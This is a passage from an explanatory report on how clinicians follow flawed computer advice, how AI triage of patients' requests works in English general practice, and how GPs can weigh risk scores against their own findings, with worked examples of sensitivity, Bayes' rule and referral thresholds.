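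These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference arose in the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read it may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, the Pakistani trial had no group without advice, so it does not show how much worse the doctors did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Its 14-point difference shows that the quality of the advice matters a great deal, but it combines the loss of correct advice with the effect of misleading advice. The Australian prescribing experiment allows the two effects to be separated. For dangerous drugs, the gap between correct and wrong alerts was 69.5 points, of which 40.8 came from losing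 the correct alert and 28.7 from false reassurance.

The first trial also cannot show how much the AI course helped, because all the doctors had taken it. They still did worse when the advice was flawed, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, in which 72 doctors used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and researchers again planted errors in three of six cases. It tested a prompt meant to make doctors check the advice more carefully. These doctors had all had AI training too, so this trial cannot measure its benefit either.

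Experience with the specific task seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. GPs see a much wider range of problems, so a GP with 20 years in practice may still have little experience of a particular one.

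*Confidence in AI in general practice* reports that when an AI tool for diagnosing skin cancer gave wrong information, only 10% of GPs correctly disagreed with it. This is worrying, but it does not show how many GPs the tool misled, because some of the other 90% may have been wrong before they saw its answer, as half of the prescriptions in the British experiment were.

### Evidence from real patients

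Clinicians also accept wrong computer readings in everyday care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. This is a better record than the students had with false alerts. A doctor looking at an ECG trace also has the evidence needed to check the computer's reading.

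The best-known field study of language-model advice in primary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The tool used a model from OpenAI, which also took part in the study. It checked the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

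Those results, like the British GPs' rise from 50.4% to 58.3%, are net figures that combine the errors the tool prevented with any it caused. To identify any it caused, researchers would need to know what each clinician intended to do before seeing the tool's response, and whether that response was right. The study is good evidence that such a tool can reduce errors overall in working clinics, but it does not show how often clinicians followed bad advice or relied on a missing warning.

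### What carries over to triage

None of these experiments tested triage, and most did not involve GPs. Receptionists may be the ones sorting patients' requests, and they have less medical knowledge with which to judge a computer's suggestion than the medical students had. But they may also be more willing to pass a doubtful case to a doctor. The experiments do not show which difference matters more.

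The computer advice was also wrong far more often than a practice should accept from software in daily use. It was wrong in 30% of the British GPs' cases and in half of the cases given to one group of Pakistani doctors. Frequent errors make an experiment practical, because researchers would need thousands of cases to study a fault that occurs once in 200. But they may also make participants more cautious. If a tool is rarely wrong, people might follow a larger share of its wrong advice but make fewer errors in total. For example, if software is wrong in 30% of 10,000 decisions and people follow a third of the wrong advice, they make 1,000 errors. If it is wrong in 2% and they follow 80% of the wrong advice, they make 160.

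Because the patients were invented, it is also unclear whether doctors would follow wrong advice more or less often in a real practice. Participants may have been careless because they could harm nobody, but they may also have been more careful than usual because no patients were waiting and no telephone was ringing.

The way people responded does carry over. They gave up right answers and checked less when a computer appeared to be checking for them, and neither a warning nor a training course was enough to prevent this. A "routine" label from triage software resembles a missing alert because it gives the reader a reason not to look further. People interviewed for *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, Health Education England's report on AI in clinical decisions, raised this concern about software that flags urgent scans. They feared that staff under pressure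 would come to treat the lack of a flag as a sign of low risk, even though a human expert still reads every image.

Following wrong advice could be a greater risk in triage than in the GP experiment because of when the advice appears. The GPs had to decide on a prescription before they saw the advice, so they already had an opinion to defend. A receptionist who opens a request with "routine" already displayed beside it may never form an independent opinion.

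Checking a triage label is also harder. The students could open a page that stated whether a drug was dangerous, and many still didn't. Practice staff can't look up whether a patient's tiredness is safe to leave until next week. If they doubt the label, they have to read the message again, search the record or ring the patient. GPs faced a similar difficulty with the QRISK2 fault, because they had no second score to compare with the wrong one.

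## AI triage of patients' requests in English general practice

English practices can already buy software that sorts patients' requests by urgency, and NHS England plans to offer an AI triage tool to every user of the NHS App by April 2028. Early users report shorter phone queues and shorter waits for appointments. The headline results omit the number of urgent cases the software treated as routine, so they provide little information about safety.

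### From a message to a place in the queue

Suppose a woman of 58 fills in her practice's online form on a Monday morning. She writes that her chest has felt tight since yesterday, especially on the stairs, and that she has probably pulled a muscle. Without AI, her form waits in an inbox with the others until a member of staff opens it. THIS Institute's *Using AI to help prioritise urgent GP care requests* explains that many forms can arrive at once, which makes it hard for staff to know which patients need urgent help.

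Patchs, an online request system sold by the software company OneAdvanced, processes the form first. According to OneAdvanced, it checks for signs of serious illness ("red flags") and sorts requests into emergency, urgent and non-urgent. It can direct a patient with an apparent emergency to 999, and it colour-codes requests so that clinicians can spot the urgent ones. OneAdvanced also describes separate models that identify the topic and present further questions about it, send requests needing medical input to a clinical inbox, and identify patients who need a face-to-face appointment. Staff and patients can accept or reject the suggestions, according to a copy of a trial registry entry on Syfrah.

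If Patchs labels the woman's message an emergency, it can immediately show her an instruction to ring 999. If the label is "urgent", a doctor will probably read the message within minutes. If the label is "non-urgent", perhaps because she mentioned a pulled muscle, she may get an appointment next week. Under-triage means giving a request less urgency than it needs, and over-triage means giving it more.

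### How software judges urgency

The oldest method is a fixed tree of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. NHS 111 online, the health service's symptom checker, works this way, according to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*. Two people who give the same answers get the same advice, and the designers can check every route through the tree. But patients have to fit their problems to the questions, and a detail counts only if a question asks about it. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) note in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* that NHS 111's systems may over-triage as a precaution when they have little information.

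A classifier uses the patient's own words to label a request. Its developers train it on past requests that already have labels, such as the urgency staff assigned. In a simple version, each x in a logistic regression formula is 1 if a particular word appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't, so "chest" and "stairs" would each raise the probability that the request is urgent. The classifier labels the request urgent if that probability is above a threshold.

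A model that only counts words cannot distinguish "chest pain but no fever" from "fever but no chest pain", because both contain the same words. More complex models take account of word order, and some can recognise different descriptions of the same symptom. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that treats "feeling pressure in chest" as equivalent to angina.

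With adaptive questioning, the software chooses each question in light of what the patient has already told it. *Healthcare leaders’ experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage* describes a chat-based system in four Swedish regions that uses a Bayesian network, a model of how illnesses and symptoms are linked by probability. In its simplest form, each answer updates the odds of an illness like this:

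new odds = old odds × (share of patients with the illness who give this answer / share of other patients who give it)

Suppose the software estimates a 5% probability that the woman has a heart problem, or odds of 5 to 95, and asks whether the tightness goes away when she rests. If 60% of patients with a heart problem would say yes, compared with 15% of the others, a yes multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 17%. A no lowers it to 2.4%. A question about her hay fever would barely change the probability, so there is little reason to ask it. If she misunderstands a question, her answer still changes the probabilities and may also lead the software to ask the wrong questions next.

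*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, NHS England's July 2026 announcement of the NHS App tool, says that the tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. The announcement does not explain how the tool chooses those questions.

Current triage systems rely almost entirely on the symptoms patients describe, according to the University of Oxford. A message about a tight chest should cause more concern if the patient had a heart attack two years ago, but software that does not read the patient's record can account for this only if the patient mentions it.

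### Advice to staff or a booked appointment

The Swedish system gives staff a report on the patient's symptoms, their urgency and the possible diagnoses, and staff decide what to do. Smart Triage, made by Rapid Health, can make the decision itself. The patient answers questions, the software works out what care she needs and how soon, and she books one of the appointments it offers. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, which helps new products spread through the health service, describes Smart Triage as the UK's only fully autonomous system for triage and booking. Management in Practice reported that it allocated 91% of appointments at one practice without staff involvement.

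Shaw and colleagues write that a human still reviews the final decision in current AI triage, and that fully automated systems are not widespread in the NHS. Smart Triage is an exception to the claim about human review. Slides published by BCS, the professional body for IT, list clinician oversight as an option, so practices can apparently choose how closely to supervise the system.

Human review may also be weaker in practice than intended. A receptionist who approves each suggestion in a few seconds has left the decision to the software. This concern is realistic, since the medical students in the Australian prescribing experiment looked up fewer dangerous drugs when they had alerts.

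### One thousand requests

Suppose a practice receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are urgent. Its triage tool flags 90% of the urgent requests (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the non-urgent ones unflagged (its specificity).

urgent requests flagged: 20 × 90% = 18

urgent requests missed: 20 − 18 = 2

false alarms: 980 × 10% = 98

The average English practice receives this many online requests in about 19 days.

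Staff will soon notice the 98 false alarms, because they will read all 116 flagged requests and find that about five out of six could have waited. The two missed patients are much harder to find because they are among the 884 requests labelled routine. A doctor would have to read an average of 442 of these for each urgent one, and may see no need to because of the label.

The harm from missing an urgent request depends on what the practice does with the routine queue. Suppose the 1,000 requests come in over ten days, and each morning a doctor reads 100 of them at one a minute. If she reads them in order of arrival, urgent patients wait about 50 minutes on average. If she reads the flagged ones first, the 18 urgent patients the tool flagged wait about six minutes on average, and the two it missed wait about 56, only about six minutes longer than if she had read the requests in order of arrival.

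The label becomes dangerous when the practice uses it to decide which requests can wait until tomorrow, or when the software books a routine appointment for the following week. The woman with the tight chest then waits for days in a queue that nobody is checking for emergencies. A clinician who trusts the order of the list will miss her because he will spend his time on the patients at the top.

The practice or the supplier could reduce missed cases by lowering the threshold for the urgent label, but this creates more false alarms. The figures here are also invented.

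| Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent requests caught | Urgent requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 15 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| 95% | 80% | 19 | 1 | 196 |

Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 95% finds one more urgent patient and adds 98 false alarms. Over-triage is not always the safe choice, because if 196 people who could have waited take same-day appointments, there may be none left for a patient who needs one.

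Alamoudi and colleagues report that in controlled studies AI triage typically has a c-statistic between 0.82 and 0.94 and a sensitivity often above 75%. A tool with a sensitivity of 75% would miss five of the 20 urgent patients. Most of these studies used past records, vignettes or hospital patients, so a tool might do better or worse with the messages patients send to their GP.

A practice can't easily measure its own tool's sensitivity. If a doctor rereads a random 100 of the 884 requests labelled routine, she has a 79% chance of finding neither of the two urgent ones. She could learn more by checking which patients with a routine label went to an emergency department or into hospital over the next few days. Even then, she would need results from many practices to estimate the rate of missed cases with any precision.

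### The case for AI triage

Alamoudi and colleagues report that monthly online requests in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, and they have risen further since. Someone has to read each one, and an urgent message may be the eightieth in the inbox. In the invented practice, the tool cut the wait from 50 minutes to six for 18 of the 20 urgent patients, which is a real benefit provided the other two do not wait much longer as a result.

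When a practice opens its phone lines at 8am and gives out appointments until they run out, patients who are at work or too ill to keep redialling may not get one. Software that ranks requests by medical need could be fairer, even if it makes mistakes.

People also make mistakes when they sort requests. One receptionist may treat a message as urgent that another would leave until the afternoon, whereas software can apply the same standard at every practice and record each decision. Shaw and colleagues list greater consistency among the possible benefits, but say that researchers still need to compare the errors of AI triage with those of humans. This comparison is crucial because a tool that misses two out of 20 urgent patients would be better than staff who miss four but worse than staff who miss one.

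Consistency also has a drawback, because a national tool that does not flag jaw pain as a possible sign of a heart attack will make that mistake at every practice that uses it. When one receptionist makes the same mistake, a colleague may notice.

### Smart Triage at one practice

Unity Insights, an evaluation firm, carried out the best-known evaluation of Smart Triage at The Groves Medical Centre, a practice in Surrey and south-west London that began using the software in October 2023. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, part of a national network that promotes new technology in the NHS, funded the work. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* reports that the evaluators looked at how well the system worked, how acceptable people found it and how it affected health inequalities. The results below come from Building Better Healthcare,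 Management in Practice and the BCS slides.

| Measure | Reported change with Smart Triage |
|---|---|
| Wait for a routine appointment | Down 73% |
| Requests for same-day appointments | Down 32% |
| Patients who needed a repeat appointment | Down 70% |
| Total appointments | Up 8% |
| Face-to-face appointments | 85% of those booked through the system, reported as a 60% increase |
| Staff satisfaction | Up 30% |

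Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that the average wait fell from 11 days to three after the system was introduced, which matches the 73% reduction. It also reports 47% fewer phone calls at peak hours.

These figures compare a single practice with its own past. Besides introducing the software, the practice moved to 15-minute appointments and offered 8% more appointments. Extra appointments can greatly shorten a queue. Suppose a practice has 100 appointments each working day, gets 100 new requests a day, and has 1,100 people waiting, so each patient waits 11 days. If it increases its appointments to 108 a day, the queue shrinks by eight people a day. After 100 working days, 300 people are waiting, and the wait is less than three days.

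Smart Triage may still have had an effect at The Groves. It may have saved staff time, making the extra appointments possible, or reduced demand by sending some patients elsewhere. But a small rise in capacity could produce a fall of this size without any improvement in triage, and an evaluation of one practice can't easily separate the effects of capacity and triage. The longer appointments might also explain part of the fall in repeat visits, since a doctor with more time can deal with more problems in one visit.

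The headline figures do not include the number of urgent patients the software gave routine appointments. The 32% fall in same-day requests could therefore mean that the software correctly recognised that many patients could wait, or that it under-triaged some who could not. Only the patients' later records could show which happened.

### The NHS App pilot in Sussex

The NHS App tool, called My NHS GP, had its first trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a practice with 23,000 patients at four sites in Sussex. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the patient answers questions in the app, which may ask for more details or a photo, and the tool writes a summary of the problem to help clinicians diagnose and prioritise it. A clinician reviews the summary, and the patient then gets a phone call or text message about what to do next.

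NHS England reported that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and that patient satisfaction did not drop. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall.

A phone queue can shrink by a larger proportion than the number of calls. Suppose 100 people ring a practice in the first half-hour and the receptionists answer 60 of them, leaving 40 in the queue. If 12 of the 100 use the app instead, 88 people ring and 28 are left waiting. The queue has shrunk by 30% but calls by only 12%, and the practice still has 100 requests to deal with. According to LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, the health secretary, James Murray, described the result as a fall of about a third in the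 volume of calls during the 8am rush, which is a larger claim than NHS England made.

*Further reflections on the misuse or misreporting of the evidence*, published in the newsletter Trust the Evidence, criticises officials and the media for presenting the Sussex result as the finding of a "trial". A shorter phone queue still helps patients who need to ring, but neither of the two published measures would change if the tool had told someone with early sepsis to see a pharmacist. A patient might even report being satisfied with wrong advice if it came quickly and politely.

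### The national roll-out and clinical review

NHS England's July 2026 plan is to extend the tool to more than 200,000 patients within 12 months, a stage that HTN reports will be in London. The tool is then due to become available to all NHS App users by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the existing ways.

It is less clear whether a clinician will review every result. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians will check all the AI's advice during the trial and can override it, which fits HTN's description of the pilot. But according to NHS England's announcement, the tool either directs patients to the most appropriate service or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. A patient the app sends straight to a pharmacy might never come to a clinician's attention. The Royal College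 of Nursing has called for qualified professionals to keep the final decision.

Patients send English practices about 9.9 million online requests in a busy month. If the tool handled them all and a clinician spent one minute reviewing each, the reviews would take 165,000 hours a month, or about 27 hours per practice. Practices and the NHS will therefore have a strong reason to review less as they come to trust the tool.

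*AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, an opinion article from BMJ Group, compares AI with new medicines, which need regulatory approval, a cost-effectiveness assessment and usually evidence from randomised trials before they come into wide use. One reply is that a triage tool is easier to change or switch off than a drug is to remove from the body, but this helps only if someone is looking for harm.

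The London stage should be large enough to do so. A population of 200,000 is about the size of 19 average practices, which together receive roughly 31,000 online requests a month. At the invented rates used above, about 620 of these would be urgent and the tool would miss 62. If only a tenth of the requests went through the app, the tool would still miss about six urgent cases a month. NHS England could look for these by linking the tool's advice to records of emergency visits and admissions.

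### Patients whom the software serves less well

A triage tool can have good overall sensitivity and still perform poorly for some patients. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 requests come from people who write fluent English and 200 from people who do not, and 2% of each group's requests are urgent.

| Patients | Urgent requests | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in written English | 16 | 16 | 100% |
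| Less fluent | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 20 | 18 | 90% |

Both missed patients are in the smaller group. Alamoudi and colleagues warn that this could happen if developers train a tool mainly on messages from younger, White or native-speaking patients, because others may describe the same symptoms differently. They found that few studies report results separately by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation. As one safeguard, they suggest reviewing a tool whenever its sensitivity differs between groups by more than a set amount, such as 5%.

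One practice could not apply this rule because it would have too few urgent cases in the smaller group. With only four, each missed case lowers the measured sensitivity by 25 percentage points. Researchers would need about 25,000 requests in total to see 100 urgent cases from that group.

Some patients never reach the triage tool. EMMA, an AI receptionist made by QuantumLoopAI, answers the telephone for GP practices. Digital Trends reports that it repeatedly failed to understand a 71-year-old woman in South Yorkshire, whose speech was affected by a stroke, when she tried to book an appointment. It also asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because the stroke had weakened one of her hands. She eventually moved to another practice, and her old one has since stopped using the system.

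Healthwatch Rotherham, the local patients' watchdog, received complaints about EMMA from other people with speech impairments and from people with regional accents. Healthwatch England has collected similar accounts of AI systems elsewhere. QuantumLoopAI says that EMMA supports many accents and languages, that callers can ask for a human at any time, and that practices can send certain patients straight to a receptionist. The last option seems the most reliable because it does not depend on the software recognising a caller's request for help.

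These individual complaints do not show how often EMMA fails, but they reveal a limit to the usual accuracy figures. Researchers calculate sensitivity from the requests that a system receives, so a patient who gives up before finishing a request does not count as a missed case, however ill she is.

Unequal use can also affect people who avoid the technology. In a Health Foundation survey, 49% of the public were willing to use My NHS GP, according to Pulse. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that 35% were willing to use the same kind of feature, called "Doctor in Your Pocket", in households where the main earner was unemployed or in casual work. In the same research, 70% of people preferred a human to check the AI's output, even if that took longer.

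Murray argues that people who use the app will free up the phone lines for those who prefer to ring. The evidence from the Sussex queue suggests this could well happen. But if app users fill the same-day appointments while others are still on hold, callers will get through sooner but find fewer appointments left. Whether they benefit depends on how each practice divides its appointments between the app and the phone.

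Digital systems could also help some disadvantaged patients. Shaw and colleagues mention tools that work in several languages, and say people may find it easier to tell a computer about an embarrassing problem. *What works* (2024), a research brief on telephone and digital triage, describes the overall effect of these systems on inequalities as uncertain.

### Studies in progress

Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen used data from real patients in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three were about primary care but used vignettes or interviews. Hospital results may not apply to general practice, where urgent cases are much rarer and the software often has only the patient's own account, without a nurse's measurement of blood pressure or oxygen level.

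The University of Manchester is running two studies of Patchs, one of which tests whether AI triage reduces delays for urgent patients. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Triage Impact*, that study uses an interrupted time-series analysis, the same method as the PRISMATIC 2 study of admissions-risk tools. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), listed it as ongoing when last updated in November 2024.

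The answer may depend on how the researchers summarise the delays. Suppose that, in the invented practice, the two urgent patients whom the tool missed wait until the next day and the other 18 wait six minutes. The median wait for an urgent patient falls from about 50 minutes to six, but the mean rises to about two and a half hours. A report on the safety of such a tool would need to give the longest waits as well as the typical one.

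ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes the other Manchester study, a four-year project to make Patchs more accurate, with an estimated 226,821 patients. The researchers will first examine how practices triage requests without AI. They will then build new models with four methods, ranging from logistic regression to a large language model, and test the best ones in the background at practices that do not use AI triage. Finally, they will install the improved models at practices that already use it, and record how often staff and patients agree with the models. At every stage they will check whether the results are fair to different groups.

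The background test is the strongest part of this design because staff will not see the model's answer and so cannot be influenced by it. When the label is on the screen, a high rate of agreement could mean that the model is right or that staff are going along with it. The same problem affects how Patchs learns, because its developers retrain it on staff responses. If a receptionist accepts a wrong "non-urgent" label, the system may treat it as a correct example and become more likely to repeat the error.

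Even in the background test, the researchers will judge the models by whether they can reproduce clinicians' decisions. Those decisions serve as the label, as cost did in the American care-management algorithm. If staff have tended to underestimate the urgency of messages in poor English, a model that copies them exactly will do the same and get a perfect score. To detect this, the researchers would need to compare the decisions with what later happened to the patients.

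Benjamin Brown, who led both studies, is a GP in Salford and a medical director at OneAdvanced, which sells Patchs, according to The Healthcare Today Podcast's *Making AI work for GPs and patients*. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, though he has also joined Alamoudi in criticising the lack of evidence for AI triage. Access to the company's data makes the research possible, but independent researchers should repeat any favourable result.

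Shaw and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, are carrying out a rapid evaluation of AI triage across the NHS for the Department of Health and Social Care. They will interview patients and staff, review the market and the existing evidence, and propose a way for practices to monitor these tools. They expect to finish by the end of January 2027. The evaluation should help the NHS decide what to measure, but it is not designed to estimate how many urgent cases any one tool misses.

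The other project, Intelligent Navigation, takes place at Wealden Ridge, the practice that tried the NHS App tool. It combines a triage product from Visiba with information from the patient's record, including a score for the complexity of their health problems. A clinician would see the woman's message about her tight chest together with her past illnesses and current drugs. Receptionists will help patients who cannot use the app. The researchers have £709,630 in public funding and will measure waiting times for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money. The project is due to end in August 2027, about eight months before the deadline for offering AI triage to every user of the NHS App.

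## How a GP should weigh a model's output

GPs already have to act on risk scores and triage labels whose accuracy nobody has measured at their own practice. They can't wait for that evidence with a patient in the room, but they can ask six questions about the output, in this order:

1. Is this the kind of patient the developers had in mind?
2. Are the inputs right?
3. What outcome and what period does the score describe?
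4. Is the score calibrated for similar patients?
5. What do I know that the model does not?
6. What would each kind of error cost?

### Checking the number

If the answer to the first question is no, the GP can stop there. QRISK3 will give a percentage for a woman with type 1 diabetes, but no adjustment would make it useful, because NICE already counts her as high-risk.

Wrong inputs come next because they are the easiest fault to fix; the GP corrects the entry and runs the calculation again. She can't check every entry for every patient, and checking only the scores that look odd would probably have missed the QRISK2 fault, because its wrong scores were believable. It makes more sense to check scores close to a threshold, where a small error can change the decision, and to start with the entries that the software filled in automatically.

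How a GP can use a model's output depends on the outcome it predicts and the period it covers. A 2% chance of developing heart disease in the next ten years is low, but a 2% chance of having bowel cancer today is close to the level at which NICE recommends an urgent referral. The American care-management score predicted cost accurately, but a doctor who took it for a measure of illness would have misread it.

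A GP has to look up how well a score is calibrated, because she will never see enough similar patients to work it out herself. Published tests show, for example, that QRISK3 overestimates risk for many people over 75. She can't calculate a corrected figure from this, but knowing that the true risk is probably lower can settle a close decision, such as whether an 80-year-old who dislikes tablets should start a statin. If nobody has tested a model in patients like hers, the true risk for a patient who scores 2% could be 1% or 4%.

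The questions about a tool's intended patients, outcome and calibration have the same answers for whole groups of patients, so a practice can answer them once for each tool and keep the answers on one page. In a ten-minute appointment, the GP then has to think only about the inputs, her own knowledge and the possible harms of each option.

A GP should decide how likely cancer is before she considers how bad it would be to miss it. Otherwise, fear of missing a cancer may lead her both to raise her estimate of the risk and to refer at a lower risk than usual, which counts the same fear twice.

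### Adding what the model does not know

Take an invented patient, a man with a QCancer score of 2% for bowel cancer. His GP notices something that is not among the model's inputs. Suppose research has found it to be three times as common in people with bowel cancer as in similar people without it. Bayes' rule, which adaptive triage software also uses, multiplies the odds of cancer by three:

old odds = 2 / 98 = 0.0204

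new odds = 0.0204 × 3 = 0.0612

new risk = 0.0612 / 1.0612 = 5.8%

The man's risk is now above the 3% threshold for urgent referral. Counting patients gives the same result. If 1,000 patients have a score of 2%, 20 would be expected to have cancer. If 30% of patients with cancer have the finding and 10% of the others do, 6 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980 would have it. Cancer would therefore be present in 6 of the 104 patients with the finding, or about 6%.

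| | With cancer | Without cancer | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 6 | 98 | 104 | 5.8% |
| Finding absent | 14 | 882 | 896 | 1.6% |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

If the finding is absent, the risk falls from 2% to 1.6%. A GP who raises her estimate whenever she finds something worrying, but never lowers it when she looks and finds nothing, will overestimate risk on average.

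GPs rarely have a published figure for how much something they have noticed changes the risk of cancer. For a patient with a 2% score, a rough guess would do, since any finding more than about 1.5 times as common in patients with cancer as in those without it lifts the risk above the 3% threshold. It takes stronger evidence to bring a high score below the threshold. If the score is 10%, a reassuring finding has to be about 3.6 times as common in people without cancer. A normal colonoscopy last month is probably strong enough evidence, though a GP's impression that the patient looks well is probably too weak to lower the score that far.

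The calculation goes wrong if the model has already used the finding. Suppose the man is anaemic, anaemia triples the odds of cancer, and his blood result was entered into QCancer. Without the anaemia his score would have been about 0.7%, so the 2% already includes it. A GP who notices how pale he is and triples the odds again will get 5.8% for a man whose risk is 2%. All 1,000 patients like him are anaemic, so his anaemia does not distinguish him from the other 999.

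A GP's observations often overlap only partly with the data the model has used. Loose clothes suggest weight loss, but they add little if weight loss is already coded in the patient's record. If it isn't, the GP should code it and recalculate the score, because the model's estimate of how much that symptom matters is based on many patients and hers would be a guess.

### Setting the threshold

The costs of error determine how high the risk must be before the GP acts. If missing a cancer is k times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, a referral is worthwhile when

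risk / (1 − risk) > 1 / k

A 3% referral threshold corresponds to treating a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A GP who considers it 65 times as bad should refer patients whose risk is about 1.5% or higher.

By the same reasoning, the threshold for phoning a frail patient is much lower than the threshold for prescribing a drug with serious side effects. The GP may also have an option between acting and doing nothing, such as a blood test or another appointment in two weeks, which limits the harm if the score is too low.

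### The case for following the score

This method assumes that GPs can improve a score by adjusting it, but research suggests that they often can't. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules usually did as well or better. Later reviews largely agreed. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of studies, depending on the analysis, and did worse relative to the rules when the evidence included an interview.

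A rule has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas a doctor who missed a cancer on Friday may give weight loss more importance on Monday.

Overriding the score often can therefore do harm. Suppose again that 1,000 patients have an accurate score of 2%. One GP refers only the 104 patients who have the finding in the table, and catches six cancers. Another refers 300 patients because she has a bad feeling about them, but the feeling is unrelated to whether they have cancer. She also catches about six cancers, but makes about 294 unnecessary referrals instead of 98.

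Meehl accepted one clear exception, known as the "broken leg". If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The fact is certain, directly affects the outcome, and is too rare for the formula to have taken into account. Similarly, a GP might know that a patient has had their large bowel removed abroad, although nobody has coded the operation. Such facts are unusual, so a GP who finds one in every third patient is probably treating ordinary information as exceptional.

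A finding that is three times as common in patients with cancer as in those without it is much weaker evidence than the broken leg in Meehl's example, which all but settles the prediction. A GP can still adjust for the finding in a way that fits Meehl's evidence if the figure comes from research, because the GP is only adding another item to a statistical rule. If the figure is a hunch, Meehl's objection to clinical judgement applies in full.

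Meehl's result may not hold for every decision a GP makes. Parry and colleagues, who ran the Wolverhampton study of flagged patients, say the evidence is inconclusive on whether data-driven tools do better than clinical judgement alone. Their study tested the two together.

### Six GPs and 3,968 flagged patients

One senior GP at each of the six Wolverhampton practices sorted the patients the software had flagged into "concern" and "no concern", using the flags and, if necessary, the full record. The researchers deliberately did not define "concern".

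| Group | Patients | Emergency department visit, unplanned admission or death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 27,424 | 520 (1.9%) |
| Flagged, no concern | 3,450 | 182 (5.3%) |
| Flagged, concern | 518 | 87 (16.8%) |

Adding the GPs' judgement raised the positive predictive value from 6.7% to 16.7% but cut sensitivity from 34.1% to 11.0%. This could be a good trade-off for a practice with little time. Of the 518 patients who worried the GPs, 87 had an event, compared with about 35 expected among 518 flagged patients chosen at random.

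The c-statistic for the whole population rose only from 0.610 to 0.614. The GPs had little chance to improve it, because about two-thirds of the patients who had an event were not on the list they reviewed. Parry and colleagues call the model's predictive ability "good", citing a c-statistic above 0.70, but none of the c-statistics in their results is that high.

Among the flagged patients, GP concern was 2.8 times as common in those who had an event as in those who did not (32.3% against 11.7%), so it worked much like the finding in the Bayes example. A judgement of "no concern" lowered the risk only from 6.8% to 5.3%. The GPs' worry therefore seems to have been more useful than their reassurance, although Parry and colleagues emphasise the GPs' ability to rule patients out. The "no concern" group also included 492 patients whom the GPs had not reviewed in time, which may have made their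 reassurance look less reliable than it was.

The GPs' judgement may partly have reflected what the data already showed. The patients who worried them were older (78 against 68 on average), had more flags (2.2 against 1.5) and were over three times as likely to be on the end-of-life register. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation but not for the flags, and did not report whether choosing the 518 patients with the most flags would have worked as well.

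A worried GP might also have sent a patient to hospital, causing one of the events that counted as a correct prediction. This is less likely to explain the difference in deaths, which were seven times as common in the "concern" group (4.8% against 0.7% within 30 days). The pilot did not measure whether the GPs' reviews improved patients' health.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

It seems sensible for GPs to form an opinion before they see a score, so that they can add their own knowledge to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that the doctor first think of possible diagnoses, then treat the computer's output as one piece of evidence and check any disagreement. However, the review presents this as a framework rather than a tested remedy, and some experiments provide evidence against it.

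*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) tested software that suggested diagnoses at the start of a consultation. Thirty-four London GPs each saw 12 actors playing patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, six using their usual record system and, on a later day, six using the software. As soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit, the software displayed a list of 16 to 22 possible diagnoses, grouped by how common they were. Ticking symptoms reordered the list.

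| | Usual system | With early suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working diagnosis | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among all those the GP listed | 58.8% | 67.6% |
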